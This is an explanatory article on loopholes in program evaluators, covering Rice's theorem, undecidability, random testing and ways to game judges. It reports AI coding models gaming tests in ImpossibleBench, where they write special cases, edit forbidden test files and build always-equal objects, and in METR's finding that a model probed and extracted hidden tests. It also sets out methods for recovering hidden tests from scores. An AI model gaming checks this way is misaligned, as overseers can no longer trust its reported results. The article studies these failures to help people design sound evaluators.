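# Can static analysis or semantic checks prevent loopholes in submitted programs?

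## Submitted programs, evaluators and loopholes

Programming contests, university courses and app stores receive programs from people they have no particular reason to trust, and companies that train AI systems to write code reward a system automatically when its program passes. In each case, a submitter writes a program, and a procedure called the *evaluator* accepts, rejects or scores it against a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. The submitter gets the grade, ranking or reward when the program is accepted, even if it is incorrect. A *loophole* is a way for a program to be accepted without doing what the evaluator's owner wanted.

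Most evaluators run the submitted program. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) describes the usual contest judge, which compiles the code, executes it on a prepared set of test inputs and checks the output. Such a *point-sampling evaluator* judges the program only by its outputs for finitely many inputs. An alternative is *static analysis*, which draws conclusions about a program's behaviour from its text, without running it on particular inputs. One might hope that a good enough analysis would find whatever the tests miss.

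### A contest on prime numbers

Suppose a contest asks for a program that takes a whole number below 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19, the range that fits into one 64-bit machine word) and answers whether it is prime. Nothing in this specification is vague, and fast, correct entries exist. One is the Baillie-PSW test, which combines two quick conditions that odd primes satisfy. In its simplest form, the first condition is that 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Some composite numbers satisfy it by accident, the smallest being 341 = 11 × 31, and Baillie, Fiori and Wagstaff (2020), in *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW primality test*, put the number of such accidents below 2^64 at 118,968,378. A complete list of them exists, and none also satisfies the second condition, so the combined test is right on every number in the contest's range. (Above 2^64 nobody has reported a failure, but nobody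 has a proof either.)

Suppose a submitter adds one line at the start of this correct test that answers "prime" when the input is 3,825,123,056,546,413,051. That number is composite, the product of 149,491, 747,451 and 34,233,211. The added line is a *special case*, a branch or table entry that makes a program behave differently on chosen inputs. The program is still right on the other 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 numbers in its range, which starts at zero, so a judge that tries a few hundred or a few million of them will almost certainly award full marks.

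A planted error is of no use by itself in a contest, but it becomes valuable once the program is in use. Software that picks large primes for ciphers such as RSA relies on tests of this kind, and Baillie and colleagues note that other researchers constructed composite numbers that some cryptographic libraries accepted as prime. Anyone who constructs such a composite knows its factors, and may be able to break the cipher if the software uses that number as a prime.

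A different entry contains no primality test. Its author has learned the test inputs and stored them in a table with the right answers, and the program returns "composite" for every other number. Only about 2.3 percent of the numbers below 2^64 are prime, so the entry is right on more than 97 percent of the range, but it is wrong on nearly every prime, some 426 quadrillion numbers.

Kratzke (2019), in *Smart Like a Fox*, found such entries among submissions to two first-semester Java courses with automatic grading. One exercise asked for a method that counts how often a character occurs in a text. A student's solution returned the expected count for each example call and 42 for any other input. Of the tricks Kratzke identified, 63 percent were of this sort, though he was looking for patterns and warns against reading the figures as frequencies.

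Keeping the tests secret makes the table harder to build, but not impossible. A judge that reports whether each attempt succeeded, crashed or ran out of time reveals a little about the hidden inputs. Forišek observes that contestants can use this to fit a wrong program to the secret data, most successfully when the answer is yes or no, as in the prime contest.

Language models write these entries too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so any program that passed had broken the specification. In the paper's example, the altered test for a primality function requires that 7 not be prime, and the cheating program includes a branch that returns this answer for 7. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection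 of repairs to real software projects. On self-contained puzzles with the same kind of alteration, it passed 2.9 percent. These rates cover every method of cheating, including editing the test files, so they overstate how often the model wrote a special case.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) provides weaker evidence. Models in the study solved more problems when the prompt included the tests, even when explicitly told not to use them. However, visible tests also help explain the task, so many of the extra passes may be honest solutions.

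A submitter can write the one-number entry without knowing the tests, by planting an error on a number that the evaluator is unlikely to try. The lookup entry works only if the submitter knows the tests. Fresh test inputs, some of them prime, would expose it almost at once but would not catch the one-number entry. Attacks on the grading machine itself, such as a submission that overwrites the judge's file-comparison tool, are a separate problem of isolating the submitted program from the machine.

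### Properties of the function and properties of the text

The contest's owner cares about the function that a program computes, which is determined by the output it gives for each input and the inputs on which it runs forever and gives none. A property that depends only on this function is a *semantic property*. The university lecture notes *Rice's theorem* describe such a property as a set of functions. A program has the property if the function it computes belongs to the set. The notes give "returns 0 on input 0" and "halts on every input" as examples. "Answers correctly for every number below 2^64" is also a semantic property.

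Properties of a program's text, such as "contains an if statement" or "is shorter than 500 characters", are not semantic, because they depend on how someone wrote the program. Properties of running time, such as "halts within a million steps on input 7" or "answers within a second for every number in the range", are not semantic either, because adding a pointless delay loop can change them without changing any output. In general, a property is not semantic if replacing the program with another that computes the same function can change it.

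The property "contains no hard-coded special case" fails this test. Suppose a program checks whether a number is prime by dividing it by every integer from 2 up to its square root. Adding a line that returns "prime" when the number is 7 creates a hard-coded special case, but the program still computes the same function because 7 is prime.

That example is artificial, but legitimate code raises the same difficulty. cp-algorithms' *Primality tests*, a programming reference, covers several ways to write the function the contest asks for, including trial division and the Miller-Rabin test. To run Miller-Rabin on an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2^s × d with d odd, and choose a base a. If n is prime and does not divide a, then either a^d leaves remainder 1 on division by n, or one of the numbers a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), ..., a^(2^(s−1)d) leaves remainder n − 1. If neither holds, n is composite. Some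 composites pass the test for some bases, but exhaustive searches have found small sets of bases that are enough to identify every composite in a bounded range. For 64-bit numbers, seven bases are enough: 2, 325, 9375, 28178, 450775, 9780504 and 1795265022. A faster version looks up its bases in a table, at a position computed from n, and needs only three rounds.

The last of these programs is correct, although it would look the worst to a reviewer searching for suspicious constants. A program can also look innocent and be wrong. *Testing for primes less than a quintillion* (2019) gives a Miller-Rabin program whose bases are the first nine primes, 2 to 23. It is correct for every number below 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 and includes a line that rejects inputs outside that range. Without that line, the program would report that 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 is prime, and it may be wrong on larger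 numbers as well. The dishonest entry gives the same wrong answer, but here the number no longer appears in the code. A rule that banned tables of constants but allowed a short list of bases would reject the correct program and accept the faulty one.

Programmers can also get around rules about a program's text by rewriting the code. Kratzke considered limiting the number of return statements to prevent lookup solutions, but found a submission that was still in substance a lookup table and stayed within the limit by joining conditions with "or", so that one return statement served many test cases.

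The program's text is still useful evidence. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a grading rubric for whether code uses a literal lookup on the given inputs, or chains of conditions keyed to them, in place of a general algorithm. A reader can often tell, and finding a crude lookup is strong evidence against a submission. This check doesn't establish whether the program is correct on every number, though, because it only concerns how the program is written.

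### Sound and complete checkers

A checker for some property can err by accepting a program that lacks the property (a *false acceptance*) or by rejecting one that has it (a *false rejection*). A *sound* checker makes no false acceptances, and a *complete* checker makes no false rejections.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, points out that a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. In the prime contest, a judge that accepted only entries matching one published, correct program character for character would be sound, but it would reject practically every honest contestant. The ordinary judge is complete if its expected answers are right and it sets no time limit, because a correct program then passes whatever inputs the judge picks. It is not sound, as the one-number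 entry shows. With a time limit, the judge may reject trial division, which can need some four billion divisions for the largest numbers in the range. That rejection is false if the specification requires only right answers, but proper if it also requires speed.

Some sources use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) coding guidelines call an analysis tool complete if it finds all violations and sound if it raises no false alarms. Meyer explains in general terms that the labels depend on whether one sees the checker as certifying good programs or reporting bad ones. Here a checker certifies good programs, so soundness always means that no bad program gets through.

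On this usage, closing every loophole means having a sound checker for the property the owner wants. Such a checker also rejects some legitimate programs, so the main question is how many it has to reject. No checker can make up for a specification that fails to express what the owner wanted, because soundness is relative to the stated property. A program can satisfy such a specification and still exploit a loophole.

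### Decidable questions and the halting problem

Whether a checker can be both sound and complete is a question of decidability in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do. A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and gives the correct answer. *The Halting Problem*, an introductory web page, includes the requirement of an answer in a finite amount of time in its definition. For example, "Is the number x prime?" is decidable because trial division always settles it. A property of programs is decidable exactly when some checker for it is sound, complete and certain to finish.

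Some properties are only *semi-decidable*, meaning that some algorithm confirms the property whenever it holds but may run forever when it does not. An example is the property "answers 'prime' when given 3,825,123,056,546,413,051", which can be checked by running the program on that number. If the program halts, its output shows whether the property holds. If it is still running after an hour, or a year, the person waiting cannot tell whether it is slow or will never stop.

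Correctness over the whole contest range is semi-decidable by the same method. The checker runs the entry on all 2^64 numbers and compares each output with that of the Baillie-PSW test. If every run ends with the right answer, the entry is correct, but if the entry loops forever on one number, the check never finishes. If each run has a time limit and exceeding it counts as a failure, it is decidable whether the entry gives every right answer in time. However, the check would take about 585 years at a billion numbers a second.

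The best-known result in the field concerns the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually halt on a given input. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (Mayr, 2025) explains that the problem is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and answer yes if it halts. It is not decidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every program and every input. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The name came later from the logician Martin Davis, who said he had been using it since 1952 (quoted in doc.surf's *halting problem*).

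Better hardware would not remove this limit. Turing proved his results for an idealised machine with unlimited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* concludes that if this machine is a reasonable model of a modern computer, then no computer that anyone could build will compute anything the idealised machine cannot. Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack, including the one the prime contest is meant to test.

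## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University in 1951. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, put it as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". "Completely recursive" was his term for decidable, and his classes were collections of sets of whole numbers, each of them a set that some program can list. The usual modern version is about programs and the functions they compute:

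> Let P be a set of functions that programs can compute. If P contains some but not all of these functions, then no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program, always finish, and answer correctly whether that program's function is in P.

The set P is a semantic property, and the "if" clause requires it to be *nontrivial*, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. Being right on every number below 2^64 is nontrivial because the Baillie-PSW entry has this property and an entry that always answers "composite" lacks it.

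### A perfect judge would solve the halting problem

Suppose somebody builds a perfect judge for the prime contest. It reads any entry, always finishes, and accepts exactly the entries that are right on every number below 2^64. Now take any program M and any input i for it, and write this entry:

```
entry(n):
    run M on input i and ignore the result
    answer whether n is prime, using the Baillie-PSW test
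```

If M halts on i, the entry reaches its second line for every n and answers correctly after a delay. If M runs forever on i, the entry never answers. So the entry is correct exactly when M halts on i. We can write the entry by pasting texts together, and the judge reads it without having to run it. A perfect judge would therefore let us determine whether any program halts on any input. Since no algorithm can do that, no perfect judge exists.

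The bad entries in this argument are bad because they hang, but a similar argument works if the owner doesn't mind hanging and cares only that an entry never gives a wrong answer. We can build an entry that runs M first and then runs the dishonest entry, the one that calls 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 prime. If M halts, the combined entry gives that wrong answer, and if M runs forever, it gives no answers and so no wrong ones. A judge that could always tell whether the planted special case takes effect would again solve the halting problem.

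Together, these two constructions prove the general theorem. For any nontrivial semantic property, a program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. If it lacks the property, we choose a program that has it and run M first. The combined program then has the property exactly when M halts. If the program that runs forever has the property, we choose one that lacks it and again run M first, so the combined program has the property exactly when M runs forever. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, comment that "Programs are completely nontransparent" and state the theorem in this sharper form, in which either the halting problem or its opposite translates into the question about programs.

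Ordinary arithmetic can take the place of the program M. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026), an unreviewed preprint with a machine-checked proof, builds two programs from a polynomial equation such as x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0. Both try all combinations of natural numbers in a fixed order until they find a solution. For this equation the search succeeds at x = 1, y = 0, z = 0, while for x² + 1 = 0 it never ends. After finding a solution, one program behaves like a program that has the property, and the other like a program that lacks it. If the equation has a solution, a perfect judge must therefore give the two programs different verdicts. If it has none, both search forever, so they compute the same function and must receive the same verdict. Comparing the verdicts would show whether the equation has a solution in natural numbers, and mathematicians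 have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every such equation. A submitter can put any of these equations at the top of an entry, so a perfect judge would have to handle them all.

### What a one-sided confirmation can rest on

An evaluator might settle for semi-deciding a property, which means confirming it whenever it holds but not necessarily detecting when it doesn't. The Rice–Shapiro theorem limits which semantic properties can be semi-decided.

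A *finite table* is a function that has values for only finitely many inputs. By the theorem, if a semantic property is semi-decidable, a function f has it exactly when some finite table contained in f has it. So when a function has the property, finitely many of its input–output pairs are enough to establish that. Every computable function that agrees with those pairs also has the property, whatever it does on other inputs.

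Both halves follow from the fact that no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one could, running it alongside the procedure that confirms halting would decide the halting problem, because one of the two would always finish.

For the first half, suppose that f has the property but no finite table contained in f does. Write a program that, on input n, runs M on i for n steps. If M is still running, the program returns f(n), and otherwise it loops forever. If M never halts, this program computes f and has the property. If M halts at step s, the program returns a value only on inputs below s, so it computes a finite table contained in f and lacks the property. Confirming the property would therefore confirm that M never halts.

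For the second half, suppose that a finite table has the property, but some function f that agrees with the table lacks it. We can write a program that, on input n, returns the table's entry for n if there is one, and otherwise runs M on i and then returns f(n). If M never halts on i, the program computes only the table, so it has the property. If M halts, the program computes f, so it lacks the property. Confirming that the program has the property would therefore again confirm that M never halts on i.

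In the prime contest, 2^64 input–output pairs establish that an entry is correct, which fits the earlier finding that correctness over the range is semi-decidable. Without the upper limit, no finite set of pairs is enough, because a program can be right on the first billion numbers, or on any other finite set, and give no answer for the rest. So no procedure can confirm every correct primality test for unlimited inputs.

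A procedure also cannot confirm every failure, if failure means giving a wrong answer or no answer on at least one number. A program that never answers fails in this sense, and its table is empty. Every function agrees with an empty table, so by the second half every function would have to count as a failure, including the correct one. A procedure can, however, confirm that an entry gives a wrong answer. It runs the entry on 0, 1, 2 and so on in parallel, a few steps at a time, and compares each new output with the right answer. *Rice's theorem* uses the same method to confirm that a program gives an output on at least one input.

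The second half is the bigger problem for anyone worried about special cases. If a finite set of inputs and outputs is enough to confirm one entry, it also confirms every other entry that produces the same outputs on those inputs. If that set omits the input where a submitter planted an error, the procedure confirms the dishonest entry too.

### Reading the source of programs that always halt

Most of these proofs rely on programs that may hang. A contest could demand *total programs*, which halt on every input, and have the judge read their source code. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem (1959) concerns this case. Suppose an algorithm reads the source code of any total program and always decides correctly whether the program's function has some property. (Its behavior on other programs doesn't matter.) Then for every total computable function f, there is a number k such that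 every total computable function that agrees with f on all inputs up to k gets the same answer as f.

The decision depends on finitely many outputs, though the number may vary from one function to another. A judge that could only run the program on inputs of its choice, without seeing the code, could reach the same decision. Hoyrup and Rojas (2018) write in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* that a machine trying to decide a property of a function f from a program p that computes it "cannot do better than just running p to evaluate f".

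The proof constructs a program that simulates the judge and makes its verdict wrong. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Suppose that for every k, some total function agrees with f up to k but deserves the opposite verdict. We can then write a program that, on input n, spends n steps simulating the judge's examination of the program itself. Until the simulation produces a verdict, the program returns f(n). Suppose the verdict arrives at step s. If it is wrong for f, the program keeps returning f(n). If it is right for f, the program switches to a function that agrees with f up to s but deserves the opposite verdict. (The full proof also has to show that the program can find such a function by searching.) Either way, the judge is wrong about the program. So an infallible judge is possible only if, for some k, every total function that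 agrees with f up to k deserves the same verdict as f.

For any bound k, a submitter could add a special case for an input larger than k, so correctness on all whole numbers remains undecidable even for programs that always halt. Reading the source doesn't help a judge that must be right about every such program, because the judge can decide only the properties it could also decide from test runs. The source does help with one-sided confirmation, where the judge only has to confirm that a property holds when it does. Hoyrup and Rojas show that the one usable fact it adds is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the function.

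The theorem has no bearing on speed, however. For programs that always halt, correctness below 2^64 can be decided by running them on every input in that range, but a reviewer who recognises the published Baillie-PSW code and knows that others have verified it for that range can answer in minutes. The theorem also applies only to judges that always give a verdict. A reviewer who may answer "I can't tell" can learn a great deal from a suspicious line of code.

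### Questions that remain answerable

Under Rice's theorem, no checker can perfectly decide what an arbitrary program computes. The theorem no longer applies if the checker is allowed to be imperfect, if the programs are restricted, or if the check concerns something other than what the program computes, although some other obstacle may apply.

Questions about a program's text are usually easy to answer. A simple scan shows whether an entry contains a table or exceeds 500 characters. Questions about a fixed number of steps on a given input are also easy, because one can run the program for that many steps and check. *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts in five steps, and Hemaspaandra and Rothe give the example of whether it runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. Whether an entry answers within a million steps on input 7 is the same kind of question with a larger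 number.

Some questions that Rice's theorem does not cover are still undecidable. One example is whether any input reaches a suspicious branch that a reviewer has found in an entry. This is not a semantic property, since deleting a branch that never runs leaves the function unchanged. But a general method for answering the question would solve the halting problem, because a submitter can place the branch directly after a run of M.

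A checker may also be sound without being complete, and practical program analysers of this type exist. If the property is undecidable, a sound checker that always finishes must reject infinitely many good programs. If it rejected only finitely many, its builder could list them as exceptions, and the checker would then decide the property. There is also no best sound checker, because making an exception for one more good program that a checker wrongly rejects always improves it.

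Rice's theorem does not rule out certainty about a particular program. The question about a single program is always trivially decidable, because either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Knowing which one is right requires a proof. For example, exhaustive computation proved that the Baillie-PSW primality test is correct for all numbers below 2^64.

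No trustworthy formal system can prove, for every entry, either that it is correct or that it is not. If one could, the judge could decide any entry by having a computer list the system's proofs until one of the two turned up, which Rice's theorem rules out. In the prime contest, the unsettled entries are ones that hang on some number when the system has no proof that they do. A correct entry always has a proof, because the complete record of its 2^64 runs serves as one. Rewriting an unclear program more clearly does not always help. Hemaspaandra and Rothe report a result of Regan's that for each proof system there is an infinite set, simple to compute, that the system cannot prove infinite, whichever program represents the set.

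### When inputs and running times are finite

Once a contest limits the size of the numbers and treats a late answer as a failure, correctness is decidable, and Rice's theorem and its relatives no longer apply. Brossard points out that, more generally, semantic properties become decidable, by trying everything, for programs with a fixed bound on their steps and on the number of states they can be in. This is the basis of *bounded model checking*, a family of verification methods that search all behaviour up to some limit. Brossard's own demonstration program, which searches for solutions to an equation, has to use numbers of unlimited size because the search would end with an ordinary fixed-width counter.

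How much this helps in practice depends on the size of the range. A million machines, each checking a billion inputs a second, could finish the 585-year check of all 2^64 inputs in about five hours. That is just about conceivable for a wealthy owner if the entries are very fast. If the entry takes a full second for each number, the check takes a billion times as long. Each additional bit of input doubles the time. For 128-bit numbers, the million machines would need around ten million billion years at the original speed, and the primes in RSA keys commonly have 1,024 bits or more.

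Whether a checker can avoid trying every input is a question of computational complexity, the study of how work grows with the size of the problem. With a fixed input length and a time limit, a program amounts to a *Boolean circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Any circuit C with n input bits can be combined with a correct primality circuit for n-bit numbers so that the primality answer flips whenever C outputs 1. The combined circuit violates the specification exactly when some input makes C output 1.

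Deciding whether such an input exists is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is the number on which the entry goes wrong. A problem in NP is complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in the class. Most specialists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. The construction resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, with C in the place of M. A submitter could also use it to hide a special case, by making the error depend on whether a scrambled version of the input equals some constant. Then only someone who knows the right number can easily trigger the error.

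Borchert and Stephan looked for a fuller analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits, and Hemaspaandra and Rothe describe and extend their work. A word-for-word analogue would be false because some nontrivial properties of what a circuit computes are easy to check. For example, one run is enough to check whether a circuit outputs 1 when all input bits are 0, since circuits cannot hang. Borchert and Stephan therefore considered *counting properties*, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. If the circuit compares an entry with a correct program and outputs 1 wherever they differ, that count is the number of inputs on which the entry is wrong.

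Every nontrivial counting property is hard to some degree. Properties that all but finitely many counts satisfy, such as "at least one error", are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Properties that only finitely many counts satisfy, such as "no errors" or "at most a thousand errors", are at least as hard as every NP problem with its yes and no answers swapped. So tolerating a few errors does not make the question easier in the worst case. For the remaining properties, such as "an even number of errors", Borchert and Stephan proved hardness for UP, a smaller class whose problems have at most one certificate for each instance. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended this to problems with at most some fixed number of certificates. They also proved a stronger lower bound for many of these properties, and showed that it cannot hold for all of them unless an unlikely relation between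 complexity classes holds.

These results are weaker than Rice's theorem because they rest on unproven assumptions and make a fast general method only unlikely, whereas Rice's theorem makes any general method impossible. They also concern the worst case as circuits grow, so they do not show that any particular 64-bit entry is hard to check. Programs called SAT solvers can check many large circuits that arise in practice, but a hostile submitter has no reason to send in a typical circuit.

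### The dispute over the theorem's practical weight

People who accept this mathematics still disagree about how much it matters. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In a discussion under *the essentialism of lesswrong*, one commenter ranked Rice's theorem among the most abused impossibility theorems, and another replied that the forum's members could not deal with it. A different post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, objected to the common assumption that one agent can find out whether another has some property by reading its source code. It argued that no such analysis can be reliable for arbitrary programs.

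Alfonseca and colleagues had published a similar argument about advanced AI systems. They argued that no procedure can certify the safety of every system, because a program that runs another program and then calls an unsafe function is unsafe if the other program halts. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge accepted this construction but rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that the same reasoning would make all programs unpredictable, including one that prints a single sentence and stops. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. Engineers work with particular programs, which they can write to be easy to verify, and the researchers wrote that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort".

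The case for optimism is stronger because an evaluator can reject hard cases instead of settling them. If an entry in the prime contest begins by searching for the solution to an equation, the judge can send it back without knowing whether the search ever ends. Honest contestants lose nothing, because testing a number for primality requires no such search. Faults are also much easier to confirm than to find. Anyone can multiply the three factors of the planted number and see that the dishonest entry is wrong, so a contest could pay rival reviewers to look for errors and check only what they report. One participant in the LessWrong debate looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The best-known optimist in this debate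 is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to him the view that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make it possible to delegate a great deal of work.

The opposing side starts from the deliberate effort that CSER mentions, because a hostile submitter will make it. An honest programmer who wants a program that halts writes one that obviously halts. A cheater chooses a program with the judge's habits in mind and needs only one input on which it misbehaves, while the judge has to be right about every input. Sending back unclear entries doesn't protect against an entry that seems clear but is wrong, such as the Miller-Rabin program with nine bases and no range check. Confirming and repairing one reported fault after another doesn't show that none are left. If few people have ever seen a trick that defeats careful reviewers,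 that is only weak evidence that such tricks are rare, since reviewers wouldn't have noticed one that worked. The optimists answer that one can still look for tricks that took experts ten or a hundred hours to find, and that running the code can often settle whether a claimed fault is real.

Kleene's theorem lets a submitter who has the code of any judge that always finishes write an entry that first simulates the judge's examination of that same entry. If the simulated judge accepts, the entry answers "composite" to everything, and if it rejects, the entry runs the Baillie-PSW test. The judge must be wrong about this entry, so a hostile submitter can defeat any judge that is supposed to be correct every time. But a sound judge never accepts a bad entry, so it must reject this one, which is then a correct primality test. The submitter gains nothing beyond showing that the judge is incomplete.

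Rice's theorem does not give cheats a way past a sound judge, meaning one that never accepts a bad program. It guarantees only that such a judge rejects some correct programs, and the programs in the proofs are ones that no honest contestant would write. The pessimists' argument is stronger against unsound judges, such as a human reviewer who accepts whatever looks obviously correct. To answer it, the optimists would need to replace "obviously correct" with a sound rule that a machine can apply. The theorem allows such rules, but it does not establish how many ordinary, useful programs they would reject.

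## How evaluators that test sample points are gamed

Most judges in use test programs only at sample points, so a wrong program can pass. How often that happens depends on how the judge picks its inputs and what the submitter knows about them. The judge does best when it draws inputs at random and the submitter can neither predict nor influence the draw. In that case, the odds that a wrong program passes are simple to calculate.

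### What random tests can find

Suppose an entry is wrong on a share e of the allowed inputs, and the judge draws each test input uniformly at random, independently of the other tests and of the entry. One test misses the error with probability 1 − e. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that t tests all miss it is

> (1 − e)^t

For small e this is close to exp(−te). The product te is the number of wrong answers that t tests turn up on average.

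If an entry is wrong on one input in a thousand, a thousand random tests find one wrong answer on average, but 37 percent of the time they find none (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Catching the error with 99 percent probability takes about 4,600 tests, the point at which 0.999^t falls to 0.01. An error ten times rarer needs ten times as many. The lookup entry in the prime contest is much easier to catch. It is wrong on about 2.3 percent of the range, so about 200 fresh random tests expose it with 99 percent probability.

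For the entry with one planted error, e is 1/2^64, so a million random tests have about a 5 in 10^14 chance of finding the error. Adding random tests is impractical, because a 99 percent chance would require more than four times as many tests as there are numbers in the range. Testing every number once would take fewer tests, because random draws repeat.

By the same formula, if an entry survives a million random tests, the judge can be 99 percent confident that it is wrong on at most about 4.6 inputs in a million. In the contest's range, that could still be some 85 trillion numbers. This may be good enough if the program's users also encounter random numbers, but not in cryptography, where an attacker who knows one number the program gets wrong can supply it every time.

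A judge can improve the odds by choosing tests that catch likely mistakes. For example, an entry might handle 1 and the even numbers correctly but check odd numbers only for the first of the two Baillie-PSW conditions. It would be wrong on 118,968,378 numbers below 2^64, but a million random tests would have only about six chances in a million of hitting one of them. A single test on 341 would expose it. *HardTests* (2025), a project on test data for programming problems, starts from the problem that a wrong program can pass ordinary tests and fail only on carefully chosen inputs.

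Hand-picked tests can catch mistakes that the judge foresees. For example, a knowledgeable judge might include 3,825,123,056,546,413,051, which is well known among people who write primality tests. But a submitter who suspects this can plant the error on some other composite number without small factors, and there are far too many of those to test. A limited number of samples is enough to verify some kinds of function, such as polynomials of bounded degree, but not arbitrary programs.

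The formula also describes a single entry, whereas many evaluators test a stream of them. Suppose a thousand entries, each wrong on its own randomly placed thousandth of the inputs, are run on the same 4,600 tests. Each has a 1 percent chance of passing, so about ten pass. A system that generates thousands of candidate programs and keeps those that pass will therefore collect the ones whose errors fall on untested inputs, even if nothing in the system is trying to cheat.

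### Known tests and repeated submissions

All of this assumes that the submitter finishes the entry before the judge draws the tests. If the submitter sees the tests first, the calculation no longer applies, because an entry that looks up the answers in a stored table will always pass. A thousand 64-bit numbers with their answers take up only about 8 kilobytes, and a million take up about 8 megabytes. Passing known tests is therefore no evidence that a program works on other inputs, unless the program is too short to hold the table.

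Submitters can work out the answers to a secret test if the judge reports scores. Suppose a contest publishes 1,000 numbers, asks which are prime, and tells each submitter how many answers were right. A submitter can first answer "composite" for every number, then change one answer at a time. If the score goes up, that number is prime, so about a thousand submissions are enough to learn every answer.

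Hiding the numbers as well slows the attack but does not prevent it. The submitter can send entries that answer "prime" for every number below c and "composite" for the rest. Moving c upward past a hidden prime raises the score by one, and moving it past a hidden composite lowers the score by one. If two values of c give different scores, at least one hidden test number lies between them. The submitter tries the midpoint and keeps a half whose two ends still have different scores. After 64 halvings a single number is left, and whether the score rises or falls as c passes it shows whether it is prime or composite. The submitter adds that number to the table and starts again. Recovering a hundred hidden tests this way takes roughly 6,400 submissions and does not require a method for testing whether a number is prime.

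A judge can slow this down by limiting the number of attempts or reporting only pass or fail, which reveals at most one bit per attempt. But some submitters do more than read scores. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

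### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure how often submitters cheat, because dishonest and honest passes get the same verdict. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues took 103 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests in two ways. A "one-off" alteration changes one expected value. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different value, so that the tests require, say, both 4 and 5 as the output for input 2.

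For the repair tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on both the official repair and the unrepaired code, and threw out any alteration that either version passed. That removed 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. The puzzles had no standard solutions to run, so a few of the puzzle alterations may be faulty.

No program that always gives the same output for the same input, such as a lookup table, can pass a conflicting pair of tests, so the models used other tricks. GPT-5 returned an object that compares as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to its code and gave a different answer on the second call. OpenAI's o3 wrote objects whose equality rule changed after the tests had compared them in another way. Many models edited the tests, which they could read and write, although the instructions forbade it. The detection formula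 assumes that a program gives the same output for an input in use as it did in the test run, and these tricks break that assumption.

Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 percent and o3 on 39 percent. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the tasks with conflicting alterations. More capable models generally cheated more, though the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The researchers suggest that even a shortcut takes some understanding in a difficult codebase.

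On the one-off repair tasks, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by writing special cases, while the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5's 76 percent therefore consists largely of special cases, if the classification, which another language model carried out, is right. Making the test files read-only would stop most of the Claude models' cheating but much less of GPT-5's.

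Instructions made a large difference on the puzzles and a smaller one on the repair tasks. Under the loosest instructions, the model was to follow the specification and pass all tests without changing them. Under the strictest, it was to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. In a separate experiment, models could ask for human help and end the task by submitting a fixed phrase.

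| Change, with conflicting tests | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict instructions, puzzles | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | not stated |
| Loose to strict instructions, repair tasks | 66% to 54% | not stated | 55% to 50% |
| Adding a way to ask for help, repair tasks | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller effect |

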